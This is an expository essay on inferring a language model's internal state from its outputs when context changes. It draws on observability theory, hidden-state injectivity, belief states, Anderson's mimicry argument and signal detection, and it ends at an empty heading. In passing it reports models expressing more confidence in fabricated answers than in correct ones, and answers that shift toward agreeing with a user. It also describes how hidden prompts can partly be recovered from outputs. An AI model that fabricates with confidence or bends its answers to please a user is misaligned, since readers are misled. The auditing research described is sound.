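# Inferring an AI system's internal representations from its outputs when conditions change

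## What an observer sees and what is hidden

An observer sees what an AI system writes or does and must infer what information it carries inside. Psychologists have long made similar inferences about people. They cannot directly observe a speaker's knowledge of word meanings, so they reconstruct it from the speaker's associations and judgements. In both people and AI systems, the rule that turns internal information into an output can change with the circumstances, so a different output does not necessarily mean that the underlying information is different.

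Suppose someone asks a language model whether cracking one's knuckles causes arthritis, and the model answers no. In a second conversation, the same person spends ten messages describing an aunt who cracked her knuckles and now has arthritis, then asks the same question in the same words, and the model answers yes. The ten messages may have changed what the model represents about knuckles and arthritis. They may instead have changed only how the model replies, for instance by making it more likely to agree with the user. The difference may also be due to chance, because language models usually pick their words partly at random.

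In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) ask a model a question, have it go through a conversation or a long reading task, and then ask again. They write the comparison as p(y | x, ∅) → p(y | x, c), where x is the question, y the answer, c the accumulated text and ∅ its absence. Both sides describe answers, and they warn in a footnote that a model's internal belief need not match what it states. Inferring the model's internal representations from this comparison requires some idea of what those representations consist of.

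### The parts of a language model

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. GPT-2-small, a small OpenAI model from 2019, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. The model replaces each token with a list of numbers, called its embedding, and adds to it a second list that marks the token's position. The results then pass through a stack of layers. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes this process as a running total. In each layer, an attention block adds information from the current and earlier positions, and then a feed-forward block, which works on each position separately, adds its own contribution.

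The running total at one layer and one position is called a hidden state, or the model's activations there. GPT-2-small has 12 layers, and each hidden state has 768 numbers. The *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a recent and much larger model with 48 layers, hidden states of 4,096 numbers and a vocabulary of 196,608 tokens.

The prediction comes from the top of the stack. The model takes the hidden state at the last layer and last position, rescales it, and multiplies it by a matrix that holds one vector for each token in the vocabulary. This produces one score per token, and these scores are the logits. The softmax function then turns logits into probabilities:

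p(token i) = exp(zᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/τ)

Here zᵢ is the logit of token i, and τ is the temperature, which is 1 by default and can be changed by whoever runs the model. Take a toy vocabulary of "no", "yes" and "perhaps", with logits 2, 1 and 0. At temperature 1, their probabilities are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The program samples a token with those probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the model again to get the next token. Two independent draws from this toy distribution would disagree about 49% of the time, so a single pair of conflicting answers about knuckles is very weak evidence of anything.

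### Internal state, context and readout

A system's internal state is the set of values inside it at a given moment that, together with its later inputs, shape its later outputs. In a language model, these values can be identified exactly. At each layer, attention computes two vectors for every token: a key, which later positions use to compute how much weight to give that token, and a value, which is the information they then receive from it. Programs that run language models store both to avoid recomputing them. Pakniyat (2026) proves in *On the Multi-Index, Multi-Rate, and Multi-Phase Dynamics...* that this store is an exact internal state, because the stored keys and values plus the incoming token fully determine the next logits. The proof relies on each position drawing only on itself and earlier positions, so new tokens never alter the hidden states of old ones. In GPT-2-small, the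 store grows by 18,432 numbers with every token (12 layers, 768 numbers per key and per value), while the model outputs one token at each step.

Context means everything that can vary while the question of interest stays the same: earlier conversation, instructions, the goal, the environment. The readout is the rule by which a state produces an output. With s for the state, c for the context and o for the output, the readout is

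p(o | s, c),

the probability of output o given that state and that context. The notation is that of Kim (2026), in *Contextual Information Allocation in Shared-State Cognitive Models*, a paper about models of human cognition and artificial agents. If the readout ignores context, so that p(o | s, c) = p(o | s) for every c, then any reliable change in the outputs must come from a changed state. If it does not ignore context, that inference is unsafe.

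A change in temperature is the clearest example of a changed readout. In the toy case, raising τ from 1 to 2 lowers the probability of "no" from 0.67 to 0.51 but leaves every hidden state and logit unchanged.

The knuckle case is messier, partly because, as Kim stresses, whether context acts through the state or through the readout depends on what one counts as the state. If the state s is the whole store of keys and values, it already includes the ten messages about the aunt. The earlier conversation can then affect the answer only through s, not by changing the readout. If s is only what the model represents about knuckles and arthritis, everything else in the store, such as the user's opinion or an instruction to be agreeable, becomes context that may change the readout. Most questions about AI systems use this narrower notion of state, and for it, telling a changed state from a changed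 readout is a separate formal problem.

Some authors use "readout" more narrowly. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) uses it only for the last step, from the final hidden state to the logits. In the broader sense, the readout covers everything between s and o, so for a hidden state in layer 5 of GPT-2-small it includes the seven layers above.

### What different observers can compute

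How much an observer can infer depends on their access to the system, which auditors usually classify as black-box, grey-box or white-box. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) defines black-box access as the ability to send queries and see outputs, grey-box access as a limited view of internals such as activations or sampling probabilities, and white-box access as access to the full system. Other papers use these labels differently, so it is safer to state what the observer receives. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) counts some fine-tuning (further training on the evaluator's own data) as grey-box, while Casper and colleagues count it as white-box. In *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026), a grey-box investigator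 has logs, prompts and records of an agent's tool calls, but no access to model internals.

An observer with access only to text sees sampled tokens. By asking the same question in many fresh conversations, the observer can estimate p(o | c), the frequency of each answer in a given context. With 100 repeats and a true frequency of 0.67, the estimate will typically be off by about 5 percentage points. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that an AI system, unlike a firm's hiring practices, is easy to query repeatedly. But each answer combines the effects of state and readout, and much of the information about the state is lost. *Meanings and Feelings of Large Language Models* (Liu, Soatto and colleagues, 2024) notes that infinitely many different activations could have produced any given word. The observer may also not see the whole context, since providers often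 place a hidden system prompt, a set of standing instructions, ahead of the user's text.

An observer who can see output probabilities avoids sampling noise. One query is enough to compute the logarithm of the ratio between two tokens' probabilities, which equals the difference between their logits divided by the temperature. In the toy case, this value is exactly 1 for "no" and "yes". The observer can also see the probability of an answer that would almost never appear in sampled text, such as one with a probability of one in a million. Some interfaces return probabilities for only the few most likely tokens, which hides most of this information.

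Actions under chosen goals are hard to rank because a record of actions may contain no probabilities. Their strength is that the observer controls the goal and the environment. After recording what the system does under many goals, the observer can ask which world model, meaning a model that predicts how the environment will respond to actions, would account for its choices. A single choice shows little. Geng and colleagues treat a tool call as implying a stance, as when a system picks a vegan restaurant, but a guess about the diner's tastes would also explain that choice.

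An observer with access to activations can see s and o separately. The observer can measure the distance between the hidden states at the last word of the knuckle question in the two conversations, or train a probe, a small classifier that predicts a property from hidden states.

An observer with the full weights can run the model on any input, compute every hidden state, and overwrite one to see how the output changes. The observer can also calculate the readout instead of estimating it. But the weights are not labeled, so the observer still has to work out which pattern among 4,096 numbers relates to arthritis.

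### The exact state, the similarities among states, and their content

The question "Did the model's internal state change between the two conversations?" has at least three readings, and people easily shift from one to another.

The exact state, meaning the numbers themselves, did change, but an observer learns little from that. Different text leaves different keys and values in the store, so the exact state would also have changed if the ten messages had been about gardening.

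An observer may instead ask whether the state for "knuckle" is closer to the state for "joint" than to the state for "violin", and whether that pattern has shifted. The pattern of similarities over a whole set of items is their representational geometry. Schiekiera, Zimmer and colleagues (2026), in *From Associations to Activations*, write the hidden state of word w at layer ℓ in context c as h_ℓ(w, c). They compare two words by the cosine of the angle between their vectors, which is 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Rotating all the vectors together changes their coordinates but not the cosines between them. Because the hidden state depends on ℓ and c, a model has a separate geometry for each layer, and potentially a different one in each context.

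People who ask about a system's representations usually want to know what the system takes to be true. For example, they may want to know whether a model now carries the information that knuckle-cracking causes arthritis. The geometry of its activations alone cannot settle this. A state that carries "cracking causes arthritis" and one that carries "this user thinks cracking causes arthritis" may lie close together because they share a topic, but only the first is a changed view about joints. Ascribing content to a state requires a further premise that ties states to facts, for example that a certain feature of the state varies with whether a claim is true, and that the system relies on that feature when it acts on the claim. Without such a premise, a researcher who finds that activations moved cannot conclude that the model changed its mind.

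### Identifiable up to a transformation

Outputs rarely determine the exact numbers in a state, but they can still reveal a good deal about it. Suppose a thermometer has evenly spaced marks but no numbers. Its owner can call any mark zero and let each step stand for any number of degrees, so any labelling x can be replaced with x′ = ax + b, where a is positive. The temperature is identifiable up to its scale and zero point. Open Measure's *Interval Scale (Dictionary Entry)* quotes the 1946 passage in which the psychologist S. S. Stevens called this an interval scale and used Centigrade and Fahrenheit as examples.

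Only some statements remain true after the relabelling. The temperatures 45, 63 and 90 °F are 7.2, 17.2 and 32.2 °C. On both scales, the second rise is one and a half times the first. But 90 is twice 45, while 32.2 is about four and a half times 7.2, so whether the last temperature is "twice as warm" as the first depends on the scale used.

A quantity is identifiable up to a class of transformations when any two versions of it that fit all the data differ only by a transformation in that class. For example, adding 5 to every logit leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged, so probabilities at a known temperature identify the logits up to one shared constant. *Exponential Family Attention* (2025) explains that neural networks are unlikely to meet the strict standard, under which equal outputs imply equal parameters, because they have more parameters than they need. A more realistic standard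 allows for an invertible linear transformation, a change of coordinates that can rotate, stretch and shear the space but can always be undone.

It is easy to see why outputs cannot do better than that. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, consider models in which the logit of token y after text x is a dot product f(x)·g(y), with f(x) the hidden state at the top of the stack and g(y) the vector for the token. Multiply every f(x) by an invertible matrix A, and every g(y) by the transpose of A's inverse. Then

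(A f(x)) · (A⁻ᵀ g(y)) = f(x) · g(y),

and no logit moves. No quantity of output data could tell the two versions apart. Whether the data exclude everything except such linear changes is a harder question, with conditions of its own.

If an observer can recover internal states only up to an invertible linear map, the exact coordinates are lost, and the cosine similarities between states generally are too. For example, the vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) have cosine 0, but a linear map that sends them to (1, 0) and (1, 1) changes their cosine to 0.71. Cosines are preserved only if the remaining ambiguity is a rotation and a uniform scaling. Content can still be preserved when cosines are not. If a flat boundary separates the states in which the model represents the knuckle claim as true from those in which it represents the claim as false, some flat boundary still separates them after any invertible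 linear map. The observer would need other evidence to learn which side is which.

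## When outputs determine the internal state

In 1956 Edward F. Moore, a mathematician at Bell Labs, worked out what an experimenter can learn about a sealed machine by feeding it inputs and recording its outputs. His machines, now called Moore machines, have a finite number of states. At each step the machine prints a symbol that depends only on its current state, and then the next input moves it to a new state by a fixed rule. Because the symbol for a given state doesn't depend on context, the main difficulty of the knuckle case doesn't arise, but the experimenter can still fail.

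Two states are distinguishable if some sequence of inputs makes the machine print different symbols depending on which of the two it started in. Moore proved that if a machine has n states and every pair is distinguishable, n − 1 inputs are enough to separate any given pair. But a single run may not reveal the starting state. In the following machine, every pair of states is distinguishable:

| State | Prints | Next state after input a | Next state after input b |
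|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 4 | 3 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| 3 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| 4 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

Suppose the machine prints 0, so it is in state 1, 2 or 3. If the first input is a, states 1 and 3 both lead to state 4, and no later input can show which of them the machine started in. If the first input is b, states 1 and 2 both lead to state 3. With two copies of the machine in the same starting state, the experimenter can try a on one and b on the other, and the two results together identify the state. This is usually possible with language models because an observer can save a conversation and continue it in several ways, whereas answering one question changes a person before they hear the next.

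The experimenter here has the machine's table. Moore also proved that no finite experiment can identify a machine the experimenter knows nothing about, because a larger machine could behave identically throughout the experiment and differ at the next step. Identifying the machine therefore requires an assumption that the experiment can't supply, such as a limit on the number of states.

Two years later the logician Anil Nerode published a way to define states from inputs and outputs alone, and Kalman (1968), in *Lectures on Controllability and Observability*, made it his main definition of a state. Let f(w) be the output after the input history w, and let wv be w followed by v. Two histories w and w′ are equivalent if

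f(wv) = f(w′v) for every continuation v.

A state is then a class of equivalent histories. If a button switches a lamp on and off, three presses and five presses are equivalent histories, so by this definition the lamp has two states. The mechanism might count every press, but if the count affects only whether the lamp is on, no experiment with the button will reveal it. Kalman notes that any two machines reduced to these classes are the same apart from the names of their states.

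### The rank condition

Kalman's test for observability applies to linear systems, whose state x is a list of n numbers. In the simplest version, with no inputs, the state changes and produces outputs by the rules

x(t+1) = A x(t),  y(t) = C x(t),

where the matrix A moves the state and the matrix C is the readout. The first output is Cx, the second is CAx and the third is CA²x, with x the starting state. Each output gives the observer equations for the same n unknowns. Stacking the matrices C, CA, …, CAⁿ⁻¹ gives the observability matrix, and the system is observable exactly when this matrix has rank n, meaning that it contains n independent equations. Waiting longer never helps, because every higher power of A is a combination of the lower ones.

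Reading one number over time can be enough to recover two. Suppose the state of a train is its position and speed, and the observer sees only the position. Two positions measured one second apart give the speed. In matrix terms, C = (1, 0) and CA = (1, 1) are independent, so the matrix with these rows has rank 2.

This works because the train moves. *When do World Models Successfully Learn Dynamical Systems?* (2025) gives an equivalent test for a readout h of one number: the system is observable if and only if hv ≠ 0 for every eigenvector v of A. An eigenvector is a direction that A stretches or shrinks without turning. If the state never changes, every direction is an eigenvector. When that state has two or more numbers, some direction gives hv = 0, so a single unchanging readout of one number is not enough to recover the state.

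Kalman also distinguishes inferring the initial state from the outputs that follow it from inferring the current state using the outputs so far. When time passes in steps and A destroys information, it can be possible to infer the current state but not the initial one. Language models are an example of this.

### One state read in two contexts

Even if the internal state is fixed, changing the context can vary the outputs. Suppose the state stays at (x₁, x₂) = (3, 7), and the system outputs x₁ in context 1 and x₂ in context 2. In a crude version of the knuckle case, x₁ could be how strongly the model represents the claim as true, and x₂ how strongly it represents the user as believing it. The model would output x₁ when the user asks "Is it true?" and x₂ when the user asks "What do I think?"

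In context 1 the readout is (1, 0). The observer sees 3, then 3 again, and the observability matrix is

(1, 0)
(1, 0),

with rank 1. The state could be 3 followed by any number at all. Context 2 alone also gives rank 1, and leaves x₁ open. One reading in each context gives

(1, 0)
(0, 1),

with rank 2, and the only state that fits is (3, 7). Varying an agent's goals to recover its world model relies on a similar idea, since different goals can make its choices depend on different parts of that model.

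Engineers face this problem when a machine has two sensors and can read only one at a time. In *Switching Observers for Linear Systems*, Sakha and Kamalapurkar (2026) designed an estimator for systems where the two sensors are sufficient together but not alone. They proved that its error shrinks to zero if the time spent on each sensor stays between fixed limits. The error may grow while the wrong sensor is on, so the proof tracks it over whole cycles. The estimator is always given the matrix A and the label of the active sensor.

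Rank shows only whether the outputs determine the state, but real outputs are noisy, so the precision of the estimates also matters. For readouts that vary over time, Kalman replaces the stacked matrix with a sum of the products CᵀC, each adjusted for how the state has moved. In the example the state doesn't move, so after n₁ readings in context 1 and n₂ in context 2, the sum is a diagonal matrix with entries n₁ and n₂. If each reading has an independent error of typical size σ, the estimates of x₁ and x₂ have errors of about σ/√n₁ and σ/√n₂. With 400 readings in context 1 and four in context 2, the matrix has full rank, but the estimate of x₂ is ten times less precise than the estimate of x₁.

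In the example, the observer cannot determine the state without knowing which context is active. Readings of 3 and then 7 fit (3, 7) if context 1 came first, and (7, 3) if context 2 did. With a language model, the wording of a question does not establish the context. The model may treat "Is it true?" as a request for agreement, so that its answer depends on x₂ while the observer records it as a reading of x₁. *Observability and Detectability of Linear Switching Systems* (2008) counts a system as observable only if the outputs reveal the active mode (here, the context) as well as the numbers, and it lets the observer choose inputs that help. In the example, an observer who could raise x₁ by 1 would see the reading rise in context 1 and stay the same in context 2.

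Outputs also fail to determine the state if the context changes it. If entering context 2 adds an unknown amount d to x₂, the second reading is x₂ + d. A reading of 7 then fits both x₂ = 7 with d = 0 and x₂ = 2 with d = 5. For the unknowns (x₁, x₂, d), the two readings give the rows (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 1), which have rank 2, but determining all three unknowns requires rank 3. Asking again in context 2 repeats the second row, so the rank stays at 2.

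A change in conditions interferes less with recovering the internal state when the observer knows about the change. *Analysis of Discrete-Time Switched Linear Systems under Logic Dynamic Switchings* (2022) gives the general condition, in which the stacked matrix has rows C₀, C₁A₀, C₂A₁A₀ and so on, with one readout and one state change for each context in the sequence. If entering context 2 doubles x₂, the second row is (0, 2), the rank is still 2, and the observer can halve the reading to get the original value. If entering context 2 resets x₂ to zero, the second row is (0, 0) and the observer cannot recover the original value.

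Some language models have a state that evolves by nearly these equations. Mamba, for example, carries a fixed-length list of numbers from token to token, and *Controllability Analysis of State Space-based Language Model* (2025) sets out the rank condition for this family. That condition assumes constant matrices, but Mamba's matrices change with every token, so the stacked form for switching systems is a closer match. Transformers are further from the linear case and need a separate argument.

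### Language models with and without hidden text

Liu and colleagues published the first analysis of whether language models are observable. They treat the model as a loop over a window of c tokens. At each step the oldest token drops out, the rest move up one place, and the new token fills the gap. They prove that an observer of the text can reconstruct the last t places in the window after t generated tokens, and the whole window after c. The proof is short, because by then the window contains only tokens the observer has seen. The original prompt has dropped out, so the observer can recover the current window but not the initial one, unless they saw the prompt.

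The "state" in this theorem is the text itself. Liu and colleagues acknowledge this, calling the window a copy of the data and reserving the term "mental state" for the activations. Computing the activations from the text requires the weights, so someone without the weights recovers only the text they have already read. The theorem is still useful because it establishes that the computation has no other input. It can fail, however, for designs that feed a vector of numbers back into the model in place of a token.

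A hidden system prompt breaks the argument even for ordinary models, because the user can't see part of the context window. Liu and colleagues measured the effect by placing a single hidden token before the user's text and having the model always choose the most likely next token. They tried 100 different hidden tokens and looked for the largest group that led to identical output over as many as 100 tokens. That group contained 35% of the hidden tokens for GPT-2 and 20% for LLaMA-2-7B, a Meta model with seven billion parameters. When the hidden item was an average of ten random token embeddings, which corresponds to no word, the largest group was about 70% for GPT-2 and 15% for LLaMA-2-7B.

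If all 100 hidden tokens are equally likely beforehand, identifying one takes about 6.6 bits. A user who sees the text that 35 of them share learns about 1.5 bits.

A better question can make the hidden token much easier to identify. Using GPT-2 and 1,000 possible hidden tokens, Liu and colleagues optimised the user's question to make the model's next-token predictions differ as much as possible between hidden tokens. The largest group of hidden tokens that led to the same output fell to about 1%, or roughly ten tokens. However, the optimised question was a vector, not text that anyone could type. The percentages also assume that the model always picks the likeliest token. Two hidden tokens can lead to the same top choice but give it different probabilities, so an observer who sees those probabilities, or samples many replies, could tell them apart.

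Undisclosed reasoning is now a more common case. Many systems write a long passage of reasoning before they answer, and providers often show the user only a summary of it or nothing at all. That passage is in the window while the model writes its answer, so the user is missing part of the state, as with a system prompt. Unlike a system prompt, which can contain anything the provider chooses, the reasoning is generated by the model from the prompt, so someone with the weights and the full prompt could sample many passages and keep those that lead to the observed answer. That would give a range of likely internal states rather than a single one. If the provider deletes the reasoning before the user's next message, it can affect later replies only through the visible answer, so the visible text again determines the window.

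In Liu and colleagues' nearest experiment, the model has a hidden slot that it fills at each step from its latest output. The user knows how the slot starts but not how many tokens go into it, which can be from one to 20. Even then, about 80% of the possibilities for GPT-2 and 30% for LLaMA-2-7B produced the same text.

*Epistemic Observability in Language Models* (Mason and Anand, 2026) explicitly includes reasoning traces in the internal state, along with retrieved documents and tool outputs, and considers an observer who receives only the response. Mason and Anand imagine a question about the findings of a 2021 study by a Dr. Yamamoto, who may not exist. Their first theorem concerns a model whose reply depends on the question alone. Such a model cannot answer correctly with probability above one half if the study exists and also decline with probability above one half if it does not, because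 the two probabilities would add up to more than 1. They remark that the result still holds with retrieval and hidden reasoning. This is too strong as a claim about behaviour because, as they acknowledge, a model that looks up the study no longer relies on the question alone. However, the observer still cannot distinguish a model that found the study from one that invented a study if both write the same sentence.

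Mason and Anand's experiments suggest that text carries more information than this implies. They asked models from four families how confident they were in their answers, and scored the replies by AUC, roughly the chance that a correct answer comes with higher stated confidence than a fabricated one. Confidence unrelated to accuracy would score 0.5. The models scored between 0.28 and 0.36, so they tended to express more confidence in fabricated answers than in correct ones. Mason and Anand treat this as a failure of the text channel, which it is for a reader who takes the stated confidence at face value. An observer who knows about the reversal can invert the score, which turns 0.28 into 0.72, not far below the 0.757 they obtained from token probabilities.

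### Different prompts give different hidden states

Hidden text changes the activations even if it doesn't change the output. In *Language Models Are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) prove that two different prompts almost never produce the same hidden state at the last token. A function is injective if different inputs always give different outputs.

The squared distance between the hidden states of any two different prompts is a function of the model's weights. The operations in a standard transformer are smooth enough that this function is either zero for all weights or zero only on a set with no volume, just as a curve on a sheet of paper has no area. Nikolaou and colleagues rule out the first possibility by constructing weights for which the distance is not zero. Randomly chosen starting weights therefore have probability zero of giving both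 prompts the same hidden state. They also show that a finite number of ordinary training steps cannot turn a region with volume into a set with none, so this probability is still zero after training.

Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the theorem alone does not rule out collisions in practice. Nikolaou and colleagues compared the hidden states of 100,000 prompts, about five billion pairs, in six models and found no collisions. In the last layer of Llama-3.1-8B, the two closest states were 0.62 apart, while the threshold for a collision was 0.000001. They also built an algorithm that recovers the prompt from the hidden states by working from left to right and trying candidate tokens at each position until one reproduces the observed state. On 100 prompts of 20 tokens each, given to GPT-2-small, it recovered every token, taking 28 seconds per prompt on average.

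None of this lets an outsider read hidden states from text. The algorithm goes from activations to text, and it needs the weights and the hidden state at every position, so only someone with access to the model's internals could run it. The 35 hidden tokens in the GPT-2 example show why the other direction fails. By the injectivity result they should all have produced different hidden states, yet they led to the same 100 tokens of output.

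The result also creates a problem for how Liu and colleagues define a prompt's meaning. They define it as the set of all prompts that produce the same activations, and they expect many prompts to share one meaning. If no two prompts ever share a hidden state, each set contains a single prompt, and adding a space to "Does knuckle-cracking cause arthritis?" would change its meaning. Exact equality is too strict a standard for comparing what states represent, and it is more useful to compare what they predict.

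### Predictive states

The predictive state of a system after some history is the set of probabilities it gives to every future output under every possible future input. This is Nerode's definition with probabilities in place of fixed outputs. Outputs can reveal no more than the predictive state, because no amount of observing them can distinguish two internal states that share the same one.

Suppose a source of symbols has a hidden switch with two settings, A and B. At each step the switch stays where it is with probability 0.9. The source then prints x with probability 0.8 in setting A and 0.3 in setting B. An observer who starts out considering A and B equally likely and sees one x should give A a probability of 0.73. This distribution over the hidden settings is called a belief state, though the term doesn't imply that whatever computes it has opinions. After the switch has had another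 chance to move, the probability of A is 0.68, and the probability that the next symbol is x is 0.64.

The belief state can also be calculated from the prediction. If b is the probability of A at the next step, the probability of x is 0.3 + 0.5b, so anyone who knows the source's rules and sees the prediction 0.64 can solve for b = 0.68. Now suppose that B is two settings, B₁ and B₂, which print and switch in the same way. No prediction depends on how the remaining 0.32 is divided between them, so the division cannot be recovered. Predictions are linear in the belief state, so they determine it if they supply enough independent equations, which is a new form of Kalman's question about rank.

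Computing belief states would help a network predict such a source well, because they contain all the information from the past that is relevant to the future. In 2024, Adam Shai and colleagues trained small transformers on symbols from such sources and found that a linear map could recover the belief state from the transformers' hidden states. Their sources were toy languages governed entirely by the hidden variable.

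Jerpelea (2026), in *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, tried the same thing with text closer to English. He had Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, write ordinary text while he pushed its activations along one of eight unrelated directions. He chose the directions from a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations down into many separate features. A hidden variable with eight values arranged in a ring determined which direction was active. At each token, the variable kept its value with probability 0.95 or moved to one of the two neighbouring values, so it typically stayed the same for about 20 tokens. Jerpelea then trained a 110-million-parameter model from scratch on 400,000 of these documents, about 102 million tokens.

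Because he knew the ring's rules and could compute Gemma's token probabilities under each of the eight pushes, he could infer an internal condition from text by calculating the ideal belief state at every token. The direction this belief state rated most likely was the active one 76.2% of the time, compared with 12.5% by chance. This result relied on complete knowledge of the readout, which real observers lack. Errors are expected because each token supplied only about 0.05 to 0.1 nats of evidence (a nat is about 1.44 bits). Over a stay of 20 tokens, that adds up to between one and two nats, and identifying one of eight equally likely values takes about 2.1.

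The new model never had access to Gemma or the labels. A linear map from its hidden states explained 49% of the variance in the ideal belief state at the best layer and picked the right direction 57.7% of the time. Jerpelea compared it with a model trained on text in which the hidden variable jumped at random to any of the other seven values. That model's hidden states explained 41% of the variance on the ring documents. So most of the result comes from recognising which push is active, and only the remaining eight percentage points can reflect knowledge of the ring. Consistent with this, the gap disappeared on tokens before the variable's first move, where the rules for moving don't help.

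The arrangement of the eight values inside the model gave clearer evidence. Jerpelea averaged the hidden states for each value and saw a ring, but he realised that traces of the previous value, which was always a neighbour, could have produced it. When he used only tokens before the first move, the ring disappeared from the two main directions of variation. He then searched for a circle in any plane and found one that accounted for 38% of the variance among the eight averages. The true order fitted better than all 2,519 other orderings of the values around a ring. In the model trained on random jumps, and in another trained on text without any pushes, the true order ranked in the middle.

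On those early tokens, the ring model and the random-jump model identify the current value equally well. They should differ in what they predict after the value changes, and their hidden states differ correspondingly. This would be expected if a good predictor organises its internal states by what comes next, but the evidence is correlational. Jerpelea tested one ring, one set of directions and one teacher model, and did not alter the hidden states to test whether the new model's predictions depend on the circle.

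## Telling a changed state from a changed readout

Unlike Jerpelea, most observers don't know the readout, and their problem is harder if they suspect that it changes with the context. Suppose a model answers yes to the knuckle question in 20% of fresh conversations and in 80% of conversations that begin with the ten messages about the aunt. The messages may have changed the state or the readout. They may instead have set a separate quantity, such as a tendency to agree with the user, which combines with an unchanged state under an unchanged rule. All three explanations predict 20% and 80%, so asking the question another thousand times would not help the observer choose between them.

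### Anderson's mimicry argument

In the 1970s, psychologists disagreed about whether people represent an imagined scene as something like a picture or as a set of abstract statements about its objects. Anderson (1978), in *The Status of Arguments Concerning Representations for Mental Imagery*, argued that behaviour alone could not settle the matter. An experiment tests a representation only together with the processes that use it, and a different representation can produce the same behaviour if the processes also differ in a way that compensates.

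His proof divides thinking into three processes. E encodes a stimulus S as an internal representation, T transforms that representation, and D decodes the result into a response, so the response is D(T(E(S))). Now take a rule f that translates every representation of this kind into one of another kind, such as a picture into a description, and that can always be undone. Build a second model from the processes

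E* = f E,  T* = f T f⁻¹,  D* = D f⁻¹,

where the process on the right acts first. Its response to S is

D f⁻¹ f T f⁻¹ f E(S) = D(T(E(S))),

because each f⁻¹ cancels the f next to it. The same kind of cancellation prevents anyone who sees only a language model's logits from detecting an invertible matrix applied to its last hidden states.

Anderson described two models of an experiment in which people see a tilted letter and decide whether it is normal or mirror-reversed. The first is a picture model, in which the letter is a grid of ones and zeros. It turns the grid by a small angle at each step until the letter is upright, then compares it with a stored grid. The second is based on statements, and the letter is a list of line segments, lengths and angles, with one entry for the tilt of the whole letter. It changes that entry by a small amount at each step, then compares the list with a stored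 list. The two models give the same answers after the same number of steps.

The argument works only if the second model preserves every distinction that the original makes between stimuli. A code that left out the difference between left and right, for example, could not mimic either model, because it would confuse a letter with its mirror image. Behaviour can therefore rule out representations that lose information people have been shown to use. Anderson also pointed out that an experiment that refutes one model refutes all its equivalents.

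Response times are harder to mimic, because T* may have to undo the translation, apply T and translate again, all in the time that T takes alone. Anderson assumed that the mimicking model could work fast enough. He conceded that knowledge of the brain might rule this out, but thought psychologists lacked that knowledge. Of the two criteria he considered besides behaviour, parsimony favoured one code for everything, while efficiency favoured separate codes for visual, verbal and abstract information, much as programming languages have separate formats for arrays, strings and lists.

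### The replies

Hayes-Roth (1978), in *Distinguishing theories of representation*, wrote that the theorem did not support Anderson's conclusions. One error he listed was the assumption that an invertible function links the corresponding states of rival theories. He held that different representations can lead to qualitatively different performance. Zenon Pylyshyn published his own critique in 1979 and returned to the dispute in a talk, *Rules and Representations* (1988). He distinguished theories that predict the same responses, which he called weakly equivalent, from theories that also agree on how the system arrives at them. Suppose two theories predict the same response times, one from an equation and the other from the number of operations the system performs. Pylyshyn expected any working psychologist to prefer the second.

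Buller's *Confirmation and the Computational Paradigm* describes a 1966 experiment by Saul Sternberg that illustrates this kind of evidence. People saw a list of one to six digits and then said whether a test digit had been on it. They took longer to answer when the list was longer, but the digit's position in the list made no difference. This suggests that people scan the whole list even after they find a match. A search that stopped at the match would give the same answers, so only the response times distinguish the two procedures.

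Pylyshyn's point is a good one against theories that take different steps, but it has less force against Anderson's construction, which copies the original step by step. Buller calls two procedures strongly equivalent when their intermediate states correspond one to one and occur in the same order, and Anderson's second model meets that definition by design. To rule it out, a researcher would need to know what the system can do in a single step. Buller similarly argues that researchers cannot choose between such theories without studying the brain processes that carry them out. Anderson answered both of his early critics in *Further arguments concerning representations for mental imagery* (1979). Neither reply lets researchers recover the format of a representation from responses alone.

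The format of a representation may not matter much to an observer of an AI system, because a model can represent the tilt of a letter as either a grid or a number. The argument becomes more damaging if the translation f can differ between contexts, because an observer can then describe any effect of context as a change in the representation or as a change in the process that reads it. This problem arises even if the system's internal state is a single number.

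### Evidence and criterion

Signal detection theory is the standard way to distinguish between what a person can tell apart and how readily they say yes. According to *Signal Detection Theory* in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, the theory applies wherever people judge from noisy evidence, such as when deciding whether a faint light appeared or whether a defendant is guilty.

Suppose an AI system sees many health claims, half of them true, and labels each one "true" or "false". Each claim produces some internal evidence x, which follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, centred on 0 for false claims and on 1 for true claims. The system answers "true" whenever x is above a criterion k. Its sensitivity, d′, is the distance between the two centres in standard deviations, which here is 1. The hit rate H is the share of true claims labelled "true", and the false-alarm rate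 F is the share of false claims labelled "true".

| Criterion k | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Share of "true" answers | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | .84 | .50 | .67 | .67 |
| 1 | .50 | .16 | .33 | .67 |

An observer who counted only the "true" answers would see them fall by half and might conclude that the system had come to doubt the claims. The hit and false-alarm rates together show that it separates true claims from false ones as well as before. To calculate this, the observer converts each rate into standard deviations with the function z, for which z(.84) is about 1, z(.50) is 0 and z(.16) is about −1. Then

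d′ = z(H) − z(F),

which is 1 − 0 = 1 in the upper row and 0 − (−1) = 1 in the lower one. The matching measure of the criterion is

c = −(z(H) + z(F))/2,

the distance of the criterion from the midpoint between the two centres. It moves from −0.5 to 0.5.

Instructions can produce this kind of shift in people. In *Boosts in brain signal variability track liberal shifts in decision bias*, participants looked for targets under instructions that stressed either finding them or avoiding false alarms. The average c was −0.13 under the first instruction and 0.73 under the second, while sensitivity was similar under both.

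To apply this method to the knuckle case, the observer would have to ask about many health claims after the ten messages, some known to be true and some known to be false. If the model now says yes more often to both kinds and d′ stays the same, the messages have not made it worse at telling them apart. The knuckle question alone gives only one rate in each context, so the observer cannot calculate d′ from it.

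### Shifts that look the same

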